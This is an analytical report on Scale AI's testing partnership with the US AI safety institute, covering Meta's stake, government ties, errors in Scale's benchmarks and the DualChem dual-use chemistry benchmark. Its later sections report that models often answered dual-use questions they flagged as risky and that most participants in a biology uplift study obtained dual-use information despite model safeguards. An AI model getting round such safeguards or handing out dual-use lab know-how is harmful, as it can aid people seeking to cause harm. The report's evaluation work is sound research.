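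This incentive tempts Scale to play up problems in private, in areas where it has something to sell, while the fear of losing a contract tempts it to play them down in a report that outsiders will see. The two do not cancel out, because a firm could give a client a long list of costly weaknesses and still write a mild public summary.

On a test of dangerous knowledge, a lower score is often safer, so more ordinary training data would make the result worse. Developers usually address this by teaching the model when to refuse. Scale can sell data for that too, because developers teach refusals partly with the same kinds of expert examples and preference ratings that they use in other training.

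Practice environments bring the two services closer together because a practice task can also serve as a test. Scale AI said at the start of 2026 that it would train models in more realistic environments of this kind, and in October it released AgentEnv, the software that it says runs all its environments. The sales argument and the test result may therefore come from nearly the same software.

Scale presents this closeness as an advantage in its published material. It said in 2024 that it had built Scale Evaluation on its experience of developing, fine-tuning and testing models for customers. That experience probably makes the tests better. Scale's findings would be easier to trust if it agreed not to sell training data to a developer to fix any weakness it had reported to the government, at least for a fixed period, but it has announced no such rule.

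### Rivals' secrets in one place

If an AI developer suddenly orders thousands of training examples on tax law or in a particular programming language, its supplier can guess what the next model is supposed to do. Reuters reported that customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with Scale so that its workers could label them. A tester with early access to a finished model would learn even more, including where the model fails.

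Scale might use what it knew about one client when testing another, for instance by writing questions around a weakness it had seen in confidential work. More plausibly, a developer that distrusted Scale would offer only a restricted version of its model or withhold records that explain an odd result. The test would then be less thorough even if Scale did nothing wrong.

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had managed work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises the findings. The reporters reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages, including project instructions and training data. Some were labelled "confidential", and some could be edited by anyone who opened them. At least seven were confidential Google manuals about problems with its chatbot Bard, such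 as its difficulty with complex questions, with instructions for contractors on how to address them. Scale had tried to hide its clients' identities, but Google's branding remained in some files.

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed. The episode is evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that Scale passed one client's secrets to another, or that a rival found the files before the reporters did. However, a pre-release test produces a list of a model's weaknesses, so a developer would have reason to ask how Scale stored its results.

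Scale had described its safeguards that same month in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). The company said that it kept each customer's data and operations isolated from other customers', that outside firms regularly tested its systems, and that it met the security standards SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. It also said that directors and staff had a duty to protect confidential information and that its conflict rules included recusal.

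These standards cover how an organisation protects information, not whether it has a reason to favour the people whose information it protects, so they do little about the other conflicts. Even on security, they did not prevent the open documents, perhaps because contractors needed to share instructions quickly and used the method at hand.

### Errors in Scale's tests

Outside reviewers have found many mistakes in some of Scale's best-known tests. In February 2025, Scale cited Humanity's Last Exam, which it made with the Center for AI Safety, as evidence of its competence. That July, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers commissioned their own expert review of such questions, which put the figure at about 18%. Even by the lower estimate, nearly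 one answer in five was doubtful in the field that the institute later chose for DualChem.

One cause may have been how the makers picked hard questions. They kept only those that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 190 of them. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the exam (50 of 240 questions). Expert reviewers are supposed to catch these errors, but checking is slow when a question takes a specialist an hour.

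SWE-bench Pro, Scale's test of programming ability, had a similar problem. Each task gives a model a real software project and a description of something to fix, and a program checks the solution. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. A task can be broken because its check rejects a correct solution or requires something the description leaves out. If correct solutions always failed the broken tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and a model that scored 56% would have solved about four-fifths of the sound tasks.

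OpenAI had an interest in the audit's verdict because it was one of the developers that the test scored, and a developer whose model did badly could gain by discrediting the test. The audit's method is therefore worth checking closely, but the tasks are public, so other people can check the claim. Outsiders cannot do this with held-out questions, so a private test needs a trusted reviewer who can see everything. For DualChem, the natural reviewer is the government partner.

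Scale does correct its tests, though SWE-bench Pro had been in use for about a year before Scale released a second version on 22 September 2026. Scale called the new version cleaner and harder to game. It acknowledged that tests built from problems in open-source software have real limitations, but said it preferred to keep improving this one rather than retire it. In March it had also revised MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, to make the scoring more reliable and less subjective, and rescored leading models.

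None of these errors shows that Scale favoured its customers, because a wrong answer key penalises every model that gives the right answer, whoever developed it. But noisy tests make bias harder to detect. If a fifth of the questions are doubtful, someone has to decide which ones to repair or drop, and a small change in that selection can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

Shortly before Scale's announcement, a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had drawn attention to AI developers' funding of evaluations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, wrote the problems with outside mathematicians. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians had not known.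 In January 2025 Epoch said that its contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have pressed harder to be open with contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

There was no proof that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and the score may have been fair. But people who had trusted the test could no longer be sure what the score meant. Scale's business with developers, by contrast, was well known, and a government body helped make DualChem and chose its subject. But OpenAI's interest in FrontierMath involved one developer and one test, while Scale has sold data to much of the industry, so it cannot solve the problem by withholding fifty questions from one customer.

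### Scale's ties to the government

People have moved both ways between Scale and the government. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, joined Scale as a managing director in 2021. In December 2024 Trump chose him to lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025, six weeks after Scale announced its agreement.

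Nominees for such posts have to sign an ethics agreement. Under general federal rules, it is also a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. For a year after leaving an employer, they should also normally stay out of any specific matter to which that employer is a party, such as a contract or a CRADA, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can still authorise them to take part.

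These rules mostly do not apply to broad policy. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan, which Kratsios's office helped to write. It gave CAISI a leading role in assessing the national security risks of advanced models and called for a larger AI evaluation industry. The plan could help Scale and other companies that sell tests, but a general plan is not a matter between specific parties, so the one-year rule would not normally cover it.

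Christina Knight moved from the institute to Scale, where by 2025 she led work on machine learning safety and evaluations, according to Lawfare. Federal law permanently bars former officials from lobbying the government on behalf of someone else over a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, but it generally lets them give advice behind the scenes. The conduct standards that the CRADA statute requires agencies to review should also cover former employees who negotiate a CRADA with their old agency.

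No public evidence suggests that Kratsios or Knight influenced the agreement. Kratsios was not yet in office when Scale announced it, the institute belonged to the Commerce Department, and Fenkell traces the idea to the institute's early days under Biden. Nothing on record connects Knight to the negotiations, and moves like hers are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess. Publishing the signed agreement, with the names of those who negotiated it and any recusals, would settle most of the remaining doubt.

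The military contracts are a larger interest. Scale says the Pentagon awarded it two major contracts in 2025, together worth nearly $200 million. One began at $100 million in September 2025, and the Pentagon raised it to $500 million in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Simplify describes that figure as a spending cap, so actual payments may be much lower. Scale also leads Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into military planning, with help from Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. Scale AI's blog lists an agreement with the Energy Department and the purchase of a national security firm in the spring of 2026.

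These contracts could make Scale reluctant to report results that its biggest government customer would dislike. A finding that a model is unreliable might embarrass an agency that has just started to use it. The center is also responsible for assessing foreign systems, and a company that depends on military work has little reason to report that a Chinese model is safer than officials have said. However, the Pentagon and the center are separate, and no one has reported such pressure.

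Scale may also earn money from the agreement indirectly. The government cannot pay Scale under a CRADA, but the work can show officials what the company can do. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" for any subject the government cared about, and the May 2026 post urged the government to commission evaluations before an emergency. DualChem is partly a sample of a service that Scale would like to sell, which gives the company a strong reason to do the work well but less reason to admit what the test cannot measure.

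Scale's close ties to government have not guaranteed it contracts. In July 2026, a court upheld the award of a $708 million contract for intelligence work to Enabled Intelligence, a start-up, over Scale, which had been doing the work.

### Who raised these concerns

The agreement itself seems to have drawn little public criticism. The first reports, in February 2025, quoted Scale's director of research and no critics. The objections in June were about Meta and customers' secrets. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the competing data company Turing, told Reuters that leading laboratories were realising that neutrality was essential. He had a point, but his company stood to gain customers who agreed with him. The closest thing to a direct statement of the problem is in Simplify's profile of Scale, which lists the fact that the company "grades the models it helps train" among the things that make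 it unique.

Criticism of evaluators in general has been much more prominent, especially since the autumn of 2026. That September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded outside evaluator. Accenture was already promoting Anthropic's products to other companies, and NPR noted that the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over those who test them, and wanted the law to require outside evaluations.

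In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider whether governments, AI companies or other organisations should develop particular tests. They treat conflicts of interest as a problem mainly when companies assess their own models, and note that developing a test and carrying it out are not always clearly separate. Scale is hard to place in this scheme because it does not assess its own models but may assess models trained on its data.

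Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules that some evaluators have adopted voluntarily. He argues that the rules cover staff who currently work for the company under test but miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that they require an evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding but do not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. His examples concern other organisations, but the second objection is relevant to any evaluator partly owned by a large AI developer.

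## Meta's stake in Scale

On 12 June 2025, four months after announcing its agreement with the institute (renamed CAISI on 3 June), Scale said that Meta was investing more than $14 billion in the company. The investment would give Meta almost half of Scale, which might have to test Meta's models.

### The terms of the deal

Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), gave the price of Meta's stake as $14.35 billion. A Scale spokesperson gave it as $14.3 billion for 49% of the company with no voting power, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) cited unnamed sources for a figure of about $15 billion, which looks like rounding. A price of $14.35 billion for 49% implies a value of $29.3 billion for the whole company, consistent with Wilson Sonsini's figure of over $29 billion. Reuters gave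 Scale's value before the deal as $14 billion.

Meta confirmed the main points in its report for the quarter ending 30 June 2025. It said it had acquired "a non-voting minority" of Scale's equity, and it recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in shares. The remaining $500 million or so must have paid for something else, possibly future data work. Two days before the announcement, *Meta’s $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two unnamed people who said that a big part of the investment required Scale to work for Meta in future, and described some of the money as an advance payment. If that advance is the part Meta did not record as shares, it is only about 4% of the price.

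TheFly, relaying Forbes, wrote that Meta would pay Scale at least $450 million a year for five years, or over half of its annual AI spending, whichever is lower, according to one unnamed person who worked on the deal. Half of Meta's total AI spending would be far more than $450 million, so the second limit matters only if it refers to a narrower budget, such as training data. If Meta spent $600 million a year on data, for example, it would owe Scale a little over $300 million. Wilson Sonsini confirmed only that the agreement would "substantially expand" the commercial relationship.

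Scale planned to distribute proceeds from the investment, and Reuters expected investors such as Accel and Index Ventures, as well as current and former staff, to gain. The deal therefore reduced Scale's need for orders less than the price suggests. Some journalists saw the deal as an acquisition presented as an investment to avoid antitrust scrutiny, though Albergotti quotes Dan Primack of Axios, who noted that US regulators can review deals that do not transfer control.

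Meta also hired Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, for a new team working on "superintelligence", as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became Scale's interim chief executive. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and by July 2026 Scale AI (2026) was calling him "Founder and Chairman of the Board". Meta owns about half of Scale and has no vote as a shareholder, but Wang, who chairs Scale's board, is Meta's chief AI officer. It is not clear how many Scale shares he kept.

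### The customers and staff who left

Google reacted first. Reuters' sources said it had been trying to spread its data work among more suppliers for over a year, but the deal led it to seek a way out of all its key contracts with Scale. It held talks with several of Scale's competitors that week. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Five sources said the reason was that working with Scale could reveal a competitor's research priorities and plans to Meta. Google and Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond, so this explanation comes from unnamed sources. By November, media reports said Google and xAI had paused their work with Scale, according to Newsio's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), but this does not establish whether they later resumed it.

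OpenAI's departure, by contrast, is weak evidence of distrust of Meta, because it reportedly began before Meta's investment. Right after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company would keep working with Scale, and added, "We don't want to ice the ecosystem because acquisitions are going to happen." Within a week, a spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI was phasing the work out, and had begun to do so before the investment because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. A company might give that reason out of tact, but Reuters and Forbes had also heard that the withdrawal began months earlier.

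The other customers' behavior is better evidence. Reuters' sources expected carmakers and the US government, which do not compete with Meta in building models, to stay with Scale. The Pentagon did stay, and gave Scale a much larger contract in 2026. Scale's competitors reported a rush of new business from the AI laboratories. Garrett Lord, who runs the data company Handshake, said demand had "tripled overnight". He had an interest in saying so, but if poor work had been the main complaint, so many laboratories would have had no reason to notice it in the same week.

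In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Droege told staff that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. He also mentioned changes in demand. The loss of customers probably contributed, though he did not present it as the main cause.

Summer Yue, the research director who had spoken publicly for the agreement with the institute that February, went to Meta, and by early 2026 she was director of alignment at its superintelligence laboratory. According to Fortune (2025), Wang had told employees that he would take a few of them with him but did not name them, so it is hard to say how much of SEAL's leadership followed. Other people continued SEAL's project with the institute.

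### How an owner differs from a customer

As an owner, Meta has a longer-lasting interest in Scale than a customer like Google, whose influence ended when it took its business elsewhere. Meta's stake may also be hard to sell because Scale's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In December 2026, Scale's incoming finance chief, Paul Vogel, said it was too early to talk about a public offering (Estrada, 2026, *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*). Meta had already bought half a million shares in the 2024 funding round, according to Fortune (2025), but its 49% stake gives it far more reason to care how Scale does.

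The stake does not give Scale a share in Meta's success, so Scale's managers gain from a good result for a Meta model only if it brings Scale more orders or pleases someone with power over them. Meta does gain when Scale does well, which gives it some reason to want Scale's tests to be honest and respected. That reason is fairly weak, because the whole stake cost less than Meta's profit in the second quarter of 2025, which was $18.3 billion. If a flattering report helped an important Meta model, the benefit to Meta could easily outweigh the damage to Scale's reputation.

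Scale probably also relies more on a single buyer, since $450 million would have been 52% of its 2024 revenue. If a blunt report on a Meta model added two percentage points to the risk of losing that business, the expected cost to Scale would be $9 million a year. But if Meta has committed to buy for five years, it cannot easily punish Scale before the commitment ends, so Scale would have some protection at first and less as renewal approaches.

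Ownership can also give Meta information, though more through people than through the shares themselves. A director normally sees forecasts and hears about large contracts. If a board paper showed that a rival of Meta planned to triple its orders for cybersecurity data in the autumn, Wang would learn something useful about that rival without opening any of its files. The employees who moved to Meta also remember what they worked on and may still have friends at Scale. Confidentiality agreements cover this kind of knowledge, but breaches are hard to detect.

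### Scale's assurances of independence

Six days after the announcement, Lennon and Levinson wrote on Scale's blog that the company would not merge operations with Meta or give it access to internal systems or customers' confidential information. They said Wang would act like any outside director, with no part in daily management or customer work, and Meta would get the same protections and restrictions as other customers. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege said of Meta, "There's no preferential access that they have to anything."

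These promises are specific, and Scale could lose its remaining customers if it broke them. But Scale made them itself, and the post does not mention any outside check on the barrier between Scale and Meta. The post is about customers' data and does not mention the institute or government testing, so it is unclear whether the recusal rule, under which Wang would step aside from decisions involving competitors' secrets, also covers test questions and results.

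The lack of voting rights is a stronger safeguard, because Meta confirmed it in a filing to the US securities regulator. Meta also told investors that it does "not have significant influence over Scale AI's operations", which is an accounting judgement about how to record the investment. American accounting rules list several signs of significant influence, including a board seat, large transactions between the companies and exchanges of managers. All three were arguably present, but Meta evidently concluded that they did not amount to significant influence. Its conclusion deserves some weight, but it does not establish that Scale can test Meta's models impartially, because a laboratory that runs its own operations can still hesitate to offend its owners.

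Wang's position as chairman weakens the argument from votes, because he was a senior Meta executive when he chaired the board that appointed Francis deSouza as Scale's chief executive in July 2026. Even if Wang stays out of discussions about Meta, deSouza knows that his chairman works there. There is no evidence that Wang used the appointment to help Meta, and deSouza came from Google Cloud, an unlikely place to recruit someone loyal to Meta.

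Scale could also argue that it now has less reason to be lenient with Meta's competitors because it earns less from them. This is true if they are no longer customers, and it would help officials judge whether a competitor's model is dangerous. But it makes comparisons less fair. Suppose a Meta model should score 70 and a competitor's should score 72. If Scale scores both three points too high, the competitor still leads, 75 to 73. If Scale scores only Meta's model too high, Meta leads, 73 to 72. Some of Scale's bias might have cancelled out in a ranking when it sold to most of the large developers, but it would not now that Scale has one dominant customer that is also an owner.

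### Testing a Meta model or a competitor's

An unfavourable report from Scale on a Meta model would be more credible than a favourable one. Suppose half of all new models have a serious problem. A neutral tester clears 90% of the sound models and 10% of the faulty ones, so a model it clears has a 90% chance of being sound. If a tester that favours the developer also clears 90% of the sound models but clears 40% of the faulty ones, that chance falls to 69% (0.45 out of 0.65). But when the biased tester reports a problem, the problem is real 86% of the time (0.30 out of 0.35), compared with 90% for the neutral tester.

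Officials could therefore take Scale's criticism of a Meta model fairly seriously, but they would want someone else to check a report that found no problems. If Scale handed over the model's full answers and the scoring rules, another team could do this simply by re-scoring a sample. With a fixed answer key, that team could re-score every answer in minutes.

With a competitor's model, the worry is instead that Scale might be too harsh, and officials could check for that in the same way. Getting access to the model before release is harder. Scale's February 2025 plan was voluntary, so a developer that had withdrawn its labeling work for fear of Meta could decline. A small start-up might be less worried, unless it also competes with Meta.

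The institute could avoid this problem by running the tests itself, under its own agreements with developers, and having Scale only write the questions. Competitors would then have to trust the institute with their models, but Scale would not need to see the models or the results. This looks like the most credible role for Scale while Meta owns so much of it.

The questions would still need protection, because a developer that obtained them could train its model on the answers. The institute could write a second, smaller set that Scale never sees and compare each model's scores on the two sets. If a Meta model got 80% on Scale's questions and 65% on the institute's, while a competitor's model got 75% and 74%, the institute would have good reason to investigate. The gap might come from a leak or from the training data that Scale sells to Meta.

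### Actual bias and lost access

No public evidence shows that Scale has favoured Meta in a test. Researchers could look for such evidence by comparing Scale's results with other testers' before and after the June 2025 deal. If Meta's models trailed a competitor's by five points on everyone's tests before the deal, and afterwards still trailed by five elsewhere but by only one on Scale's, the change would need an explanation. It would not prove that anyone had altered a score, since Meta might have been buying more of Scale's training data. The comparison would also need many models and similar tests, because a difference of a few points can easily come from chance.

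Reuters' sources described companies that lost trust in Scale and were withdrawing data work because of what Meta might learn. The sources did not claim that Scale had passed anything on. The withdrawn work was not safety testing, but it seems safe to infer that the companies would also have kept unreleased models from Scale, because early access would expose much the same kind of secret.

Developers' reluctance to share their models with Scale may harm a voluntary testing service more than bias would. An official who suspects bias can ask for a second opinion on a report, but there is no report to check if the developer never volunteers its model. Scale can lose the access it needs even if its evaluations are honest. Large developers can work with the institute directly, so the government may still be able to evaluate their models. The greatest damage was to Scale's plan to serve developers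 of every size.

### The agreement after the deal

It is unclear whether the institute reviewed its agreement with Scale after Meta's purchase. The institute did not end the work, since DualChem came out of the same agreement sixteen months later. If the signed agreement followed NIST's template, the institute could have withdrawn from it with thirty days' notice.

Keeping the agreement was defensible if Scale's job was to write questions on a subject the government had chosen. The institute should still have asked which Scale employees could see the private questions, whether those who left for Meta had lost their access, and whether Wang had to stay out of decisions about the project. Either side could have published this information without revealing any test material.

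### Ownership and leadership in 2026

Meta's stake appears not to have changed since the deal. In December 2026, Estrada still reported that Meta held a 49% non-voting stake and that Scale's latest confirmed valuation was $29 billion. Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, and Meta was still a customer.

The management is mostly new. DeSouza replaced Droege on 10 August 2026, after fourteen months of interim leadership. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and, before that, ran the genomics company Illumina. Vogel, a former finance chief of Spotify, is due to succeed Dennis Cinelli on 11 January 2027. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), deSouza said he wanted to expand the applications business and deepen the company's work with leading AI laboratories, so he evidently still sees Meta's competitors as possible customers.

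*Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business, which builds AI tools for companies and governments, is on course to overtake its data business within eighteen months. If that happens, Scale will depend less on selling training data to developers, and perhaps less on Meta. But its applications run on models from those same developers. If Scale built a hospital's software on one of these models and then found a serious fault in the model during a government test, it would have to explain the fault to the hospital.

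## What the partnership produced and who tested models for the government

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released on 28 October 2026, is the only published product of Scale's agreement with the institute. There is no public record of a developer testing a model with Scale under the agreement, or of any government institute receiving results from such a test. In the same period, the institute itself ran dozens of evaluations under direct agreements with large developers.

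### Twenty months of the agreement

In its February 2025 announcement, Scale promised more details "in the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have published them. A start-up considering the service would have needed to know at least which tests it could take, what they cost and how to apply.

Scale Labs' *Papers*, a list of the company's research, has more than thirty entries from the year after the announcement. None of the titles mentions the institute or the agreement, but some of the work is on closely related subjects. Christina Knight, the institute's former policy adviser, led FORTRESS, a June 2025 evaluation of risks to national security and public safety. In November 2025 Scale's researchers and outside colleagues published a paper on how to assess the biological risks of openly available models trained on biological data. Scale could therefore build tests of dangerous abilities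 within months, so the twenty-month wait for DualChem probably had other causes. During that time the institute changed its name and its leaders, and Meta bought its stake in Scale, but Scale does not appear to have given a reason for the delay.

The lack of any known customer doesn't show that nobody used the service, because Scale's plan let developers keep their results private. If each developer that used it had a 10% chance of mentioning it publicly, there would be a 59% chance that none of five developers did, but only about a 1.5% chance that none of forty did. A few developers could well have had models tested privately, but wide use of the service is unlikely.

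Sehwag calls DualChem the first benchmark to result from the agreement, so developers probably had no finished joint test to take until the autumn of 2026. Scale could have tested models with its own older benchmarks, but it was already selling that service before the agreement. When FedScoop asked about other work with the center, Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that discussions were going well but that he could not share details.

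### How Scale built DualChem

DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry. They cover how to design molecules, make and purify them, check the product, and handle information. All the questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help with legitimate research or with something harmful.

Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote DualChem's questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked each one before Scale included it. The center and other government specialists advised on the test's scope and question categories, but Scale does not describe them as writing questions or approving answers. Scale's experts therefore decided what counts as a correct answer. Outside reviewers have found many wrong answers in earlier Scale tests, so it would be worth having a sample of DualChem checked independently.

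Many older safety tests use plainly harmful requests. A model can do well on those by learning to refuse requests that contain certain words, so a good score is little evidence of how it handles a request that sounds like ordinary laboratory work. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since a chemist can use the same process to make a good material or a bad one. A graduate student whose experiment has failed might ask the same question as someone with worse intentions.

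Ambiguous requests are harder to score than plainly harmful ones, for which the tester can count a refusal as a pass. Refusing an ambiguous request may let down a student, but answering it may help a criminal, so neither response is simply right. Scale therefore assessed separately whether a model answered correctly, whether it identified the question as dual-use, how serious it rated the risk, and whether it refused.

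### What the models scored

Scale tested more than thirty leading models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of sampling error of about four points either way, so the best models were clearly better than average. Two models that scored 58% and 60% would be too close to rank with confidence.

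Scale calls this high performance. It is hard to judge without knowing the form of the questions, which Scale's announcement does not specify. If each question had four options and a model guessed whenever it did not know the answer, its score S and the proportion K that it really knew would be related by

S = K + (1 − K)/4.

A score of 50% would then mean that the model knew about 33% of the answers, and a score of 67% would mean about 56%. If the models had to write their own answers, lucky guesses would be rare and the scores would need little correction.

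A fixed test like DualChem also leaves out much of what it takes to succeed in a laboratory. A person can have the right answer and still lack the equipment, materials or manual skill to use it. Officials would need other evidence to assess what the test leaves out.

### The study with chemistry graduates

Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores on dual-use tasks rose from about 32% to about 48% with help from a language model. This gain is the benchmark's evidence of uplift from a model. Scale's announcement, which summarises a longer paper, does not give the number of participants or describe what help, if any, they had when they scored 32%.

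More participants make the result more precise. Suppose people's scores typically differ from their group's average by 15 points. With ten people working with a model and ten without, a measured gain of 16 points would be consistent with a true gain of about 3 to 29. Officials could reasonably ignore a gain of 3 points but worry about one of 29. With a hundred people in each group, the range would narrow to about 12 to 20.

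The comparison matters even more, because an official needs to know what a model adds to the sources people already have. If the lower score came from people working from memory, the study would show only that a model is better than no help, which is also true of a textbook. If the same graduates could have scored 44% with a search engine, the model would have added only 4 points.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, Scale researchers and outside partners gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. The beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests with only the internet, and the beginners with models beat them on three. Nearly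 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The biology study's factor of four and DualChem's increase of one half do not show that models help less in chemistry, because the biology study tested beginners, set different tasks and had a known comparison. Sehwag told FedScoop that DualChem's researchers also wanted to know how much uplift "a novice" could get, but a person with a chemistry degree is not a novice in the ordinary sense. A graduate knows the vocabulary, can ask a precise question and will notice an absurd reply.

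Real beginners might gain more than 16 points, because they have more to learn, or fewer, because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the result doesn't set an upper or lower limit for them. Graduates are still a sensible group to study, because there are many of them and they may need less help to do something dangerous. Scale should describe the result as uplift for chemistry graduates.

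The graduates' score with help, 48%, was slightly below the average for models working alone and well below the best model's 67%. If the human study used similar questions, the graduates got less out of the models than they could have. In the biology study, too, models alone often did better than the beginners who used them. People may ask poor questions or reject correct answers. The measured uplift could therefore understate how much the models would help someone skilled at using them.

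The government is still working out how to run such studies. On 24 November 2026, four weeks after DualChem appeared, the center published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance open for public comment until 22 February. Once final, the guidance should give outsiders a standard for judging Scale's human study and give Scale a reason to report the next one more fully.

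### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

Models often recognised that DualChem's questions were dual-use but answered most of them anyway. Scale found only a weak connection between recognising a risk and refusing to answer, and Sehwag told FedScoop that this was the result that surprised her most.

In a made-up example of a weak connection, a model flags 300 of the 600 questions as dual-use. It refuses 30 of the flagged questions (10%) and 24 of the others (8%). The correlation between flagging and refusing is about 0.03, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. If the model instead refused 240 of the flagged questions and 6 of the others, the correlation would be about 0.79.

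A model may be right to answer a flagged question, since most people who ask about purifying a compound have good reasons and the benefit of helping might outweigh the risk. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had low benefit and high risk, and to answer more often when the reverse was true, but they did not find that pattern. The models' answers therefore seem to have depended little on the balance of risk and benefit.

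A developer could train its model to refuse every question it flags, but the model would then turn away many people who mean no harm. If two of every thousand people who ask a dual-use question mean harm, it would also refuse the other 998. The developer would want the model to refuse only the most serious questions, but Scale's third finding is that models are poor at identifying them. Their ratings of how serious a question was agreed only weakly with those of human experts. This result is hard to interpret because Scale's announcement does not report how well the experts agreed with one another, and no model can match experts who disagree among themselves.

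Scale concludes that refusals alone may not be enough to manage dual-use questions. This seems right and is probably DualChem's most useful result. A single chemistry question often contains too little information for a model to tell what the person wants, however well the model reasons. Developers may have to look at a user's whole series of requests, or give verified laboratories more access than anonymous users. DualChem cannot test those measures because it scores questions one at a time.

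### DualChem compared with the plan

A benchmark is a normal and respectable result for a research agreement, but it falls well short of the testing service for developers of any size that Scale announced in February 2025. That service would also need developers willing to submit models, a secure way to test them before release, and a procedure for reporting the results. Nothing published with DualChem describes any of these. Scale chose and ran the roughly thirty models itself and does not describe any of them as unreleased. If all of them were on public sale, Scale did not need any developer's cooperation to test them.

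In 2025 Scale suggested tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale later asked the government which area of national security to start with, and that the government chose chemistry. Chemistry was a better subject because government specialists know things about chemical threats that a company may not, whereas developers can run the many public tests of mathematics and coding without help.

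The change also gave the work a different audience. A small company checking whether its coding assistant is ready for release will learn little from 600 chemistry questions. Fenkell called DualChem another tool the government can use to assess risk, and Sehwag writes that such assessments can help policymakers and the officials who buy software. Fenkell says the government must analyse the results, and for that it needs staff who can interpret a score of 67%.

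The center does not seem to have said whether it uses DualChem. FedScoop's report on the release quotes two people from Scale and nobody from the government. Until the center or a developer discloses a result, outsiders can judge the benchmark only from Scale's description.

### The memorandum with Korea

Scale AI's main attempt to take the American arrangement abroad is its October 2025 memorandum with the Korea AI Safety Institute. The company announced the memorandum at a forum in Seoul and said it built on existing joint work.

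The two sides planned to do research together, including new benchmarks and red teaming. They would help develop safety standards that other countries could adopt, and they would contribute to policy, including how South Korea puts its AI Basic Act into practice. They also intended to share data with each other.

Scale's description of the memorandum doesn't include a promise to test models before release, or a promise by the Korean institute to accept tests that Scale ran in the United States. The memorandum therefore looks more like a second research partnership than a step towards a shared test. No joint benchmark, red-teaming report or standard appears to have come out of it by late 2026. That is slow but not a strong sign of failure, since the American agreement took longer to produce anything.

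Large developers have meanwhile dealt with each government separately. Microsoft announced an agreement with the British institute alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Scale wanted to remove this duplication, but a company of Microsoft's size can easily afford it. Smaller developers would benefit more from a shared test, but Scale has shown the fewest results for them.

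### The government's own evaluations

By May 2026 the center had completed more than forty evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in force. A spokesperson told Axios that they "reflect updated MOUs", meaning that the center had renegotiated the original memoranda to match the new administration's priorities. The center then had agreements with five of the largest developers, but not with Meta, which owns part of Scale.

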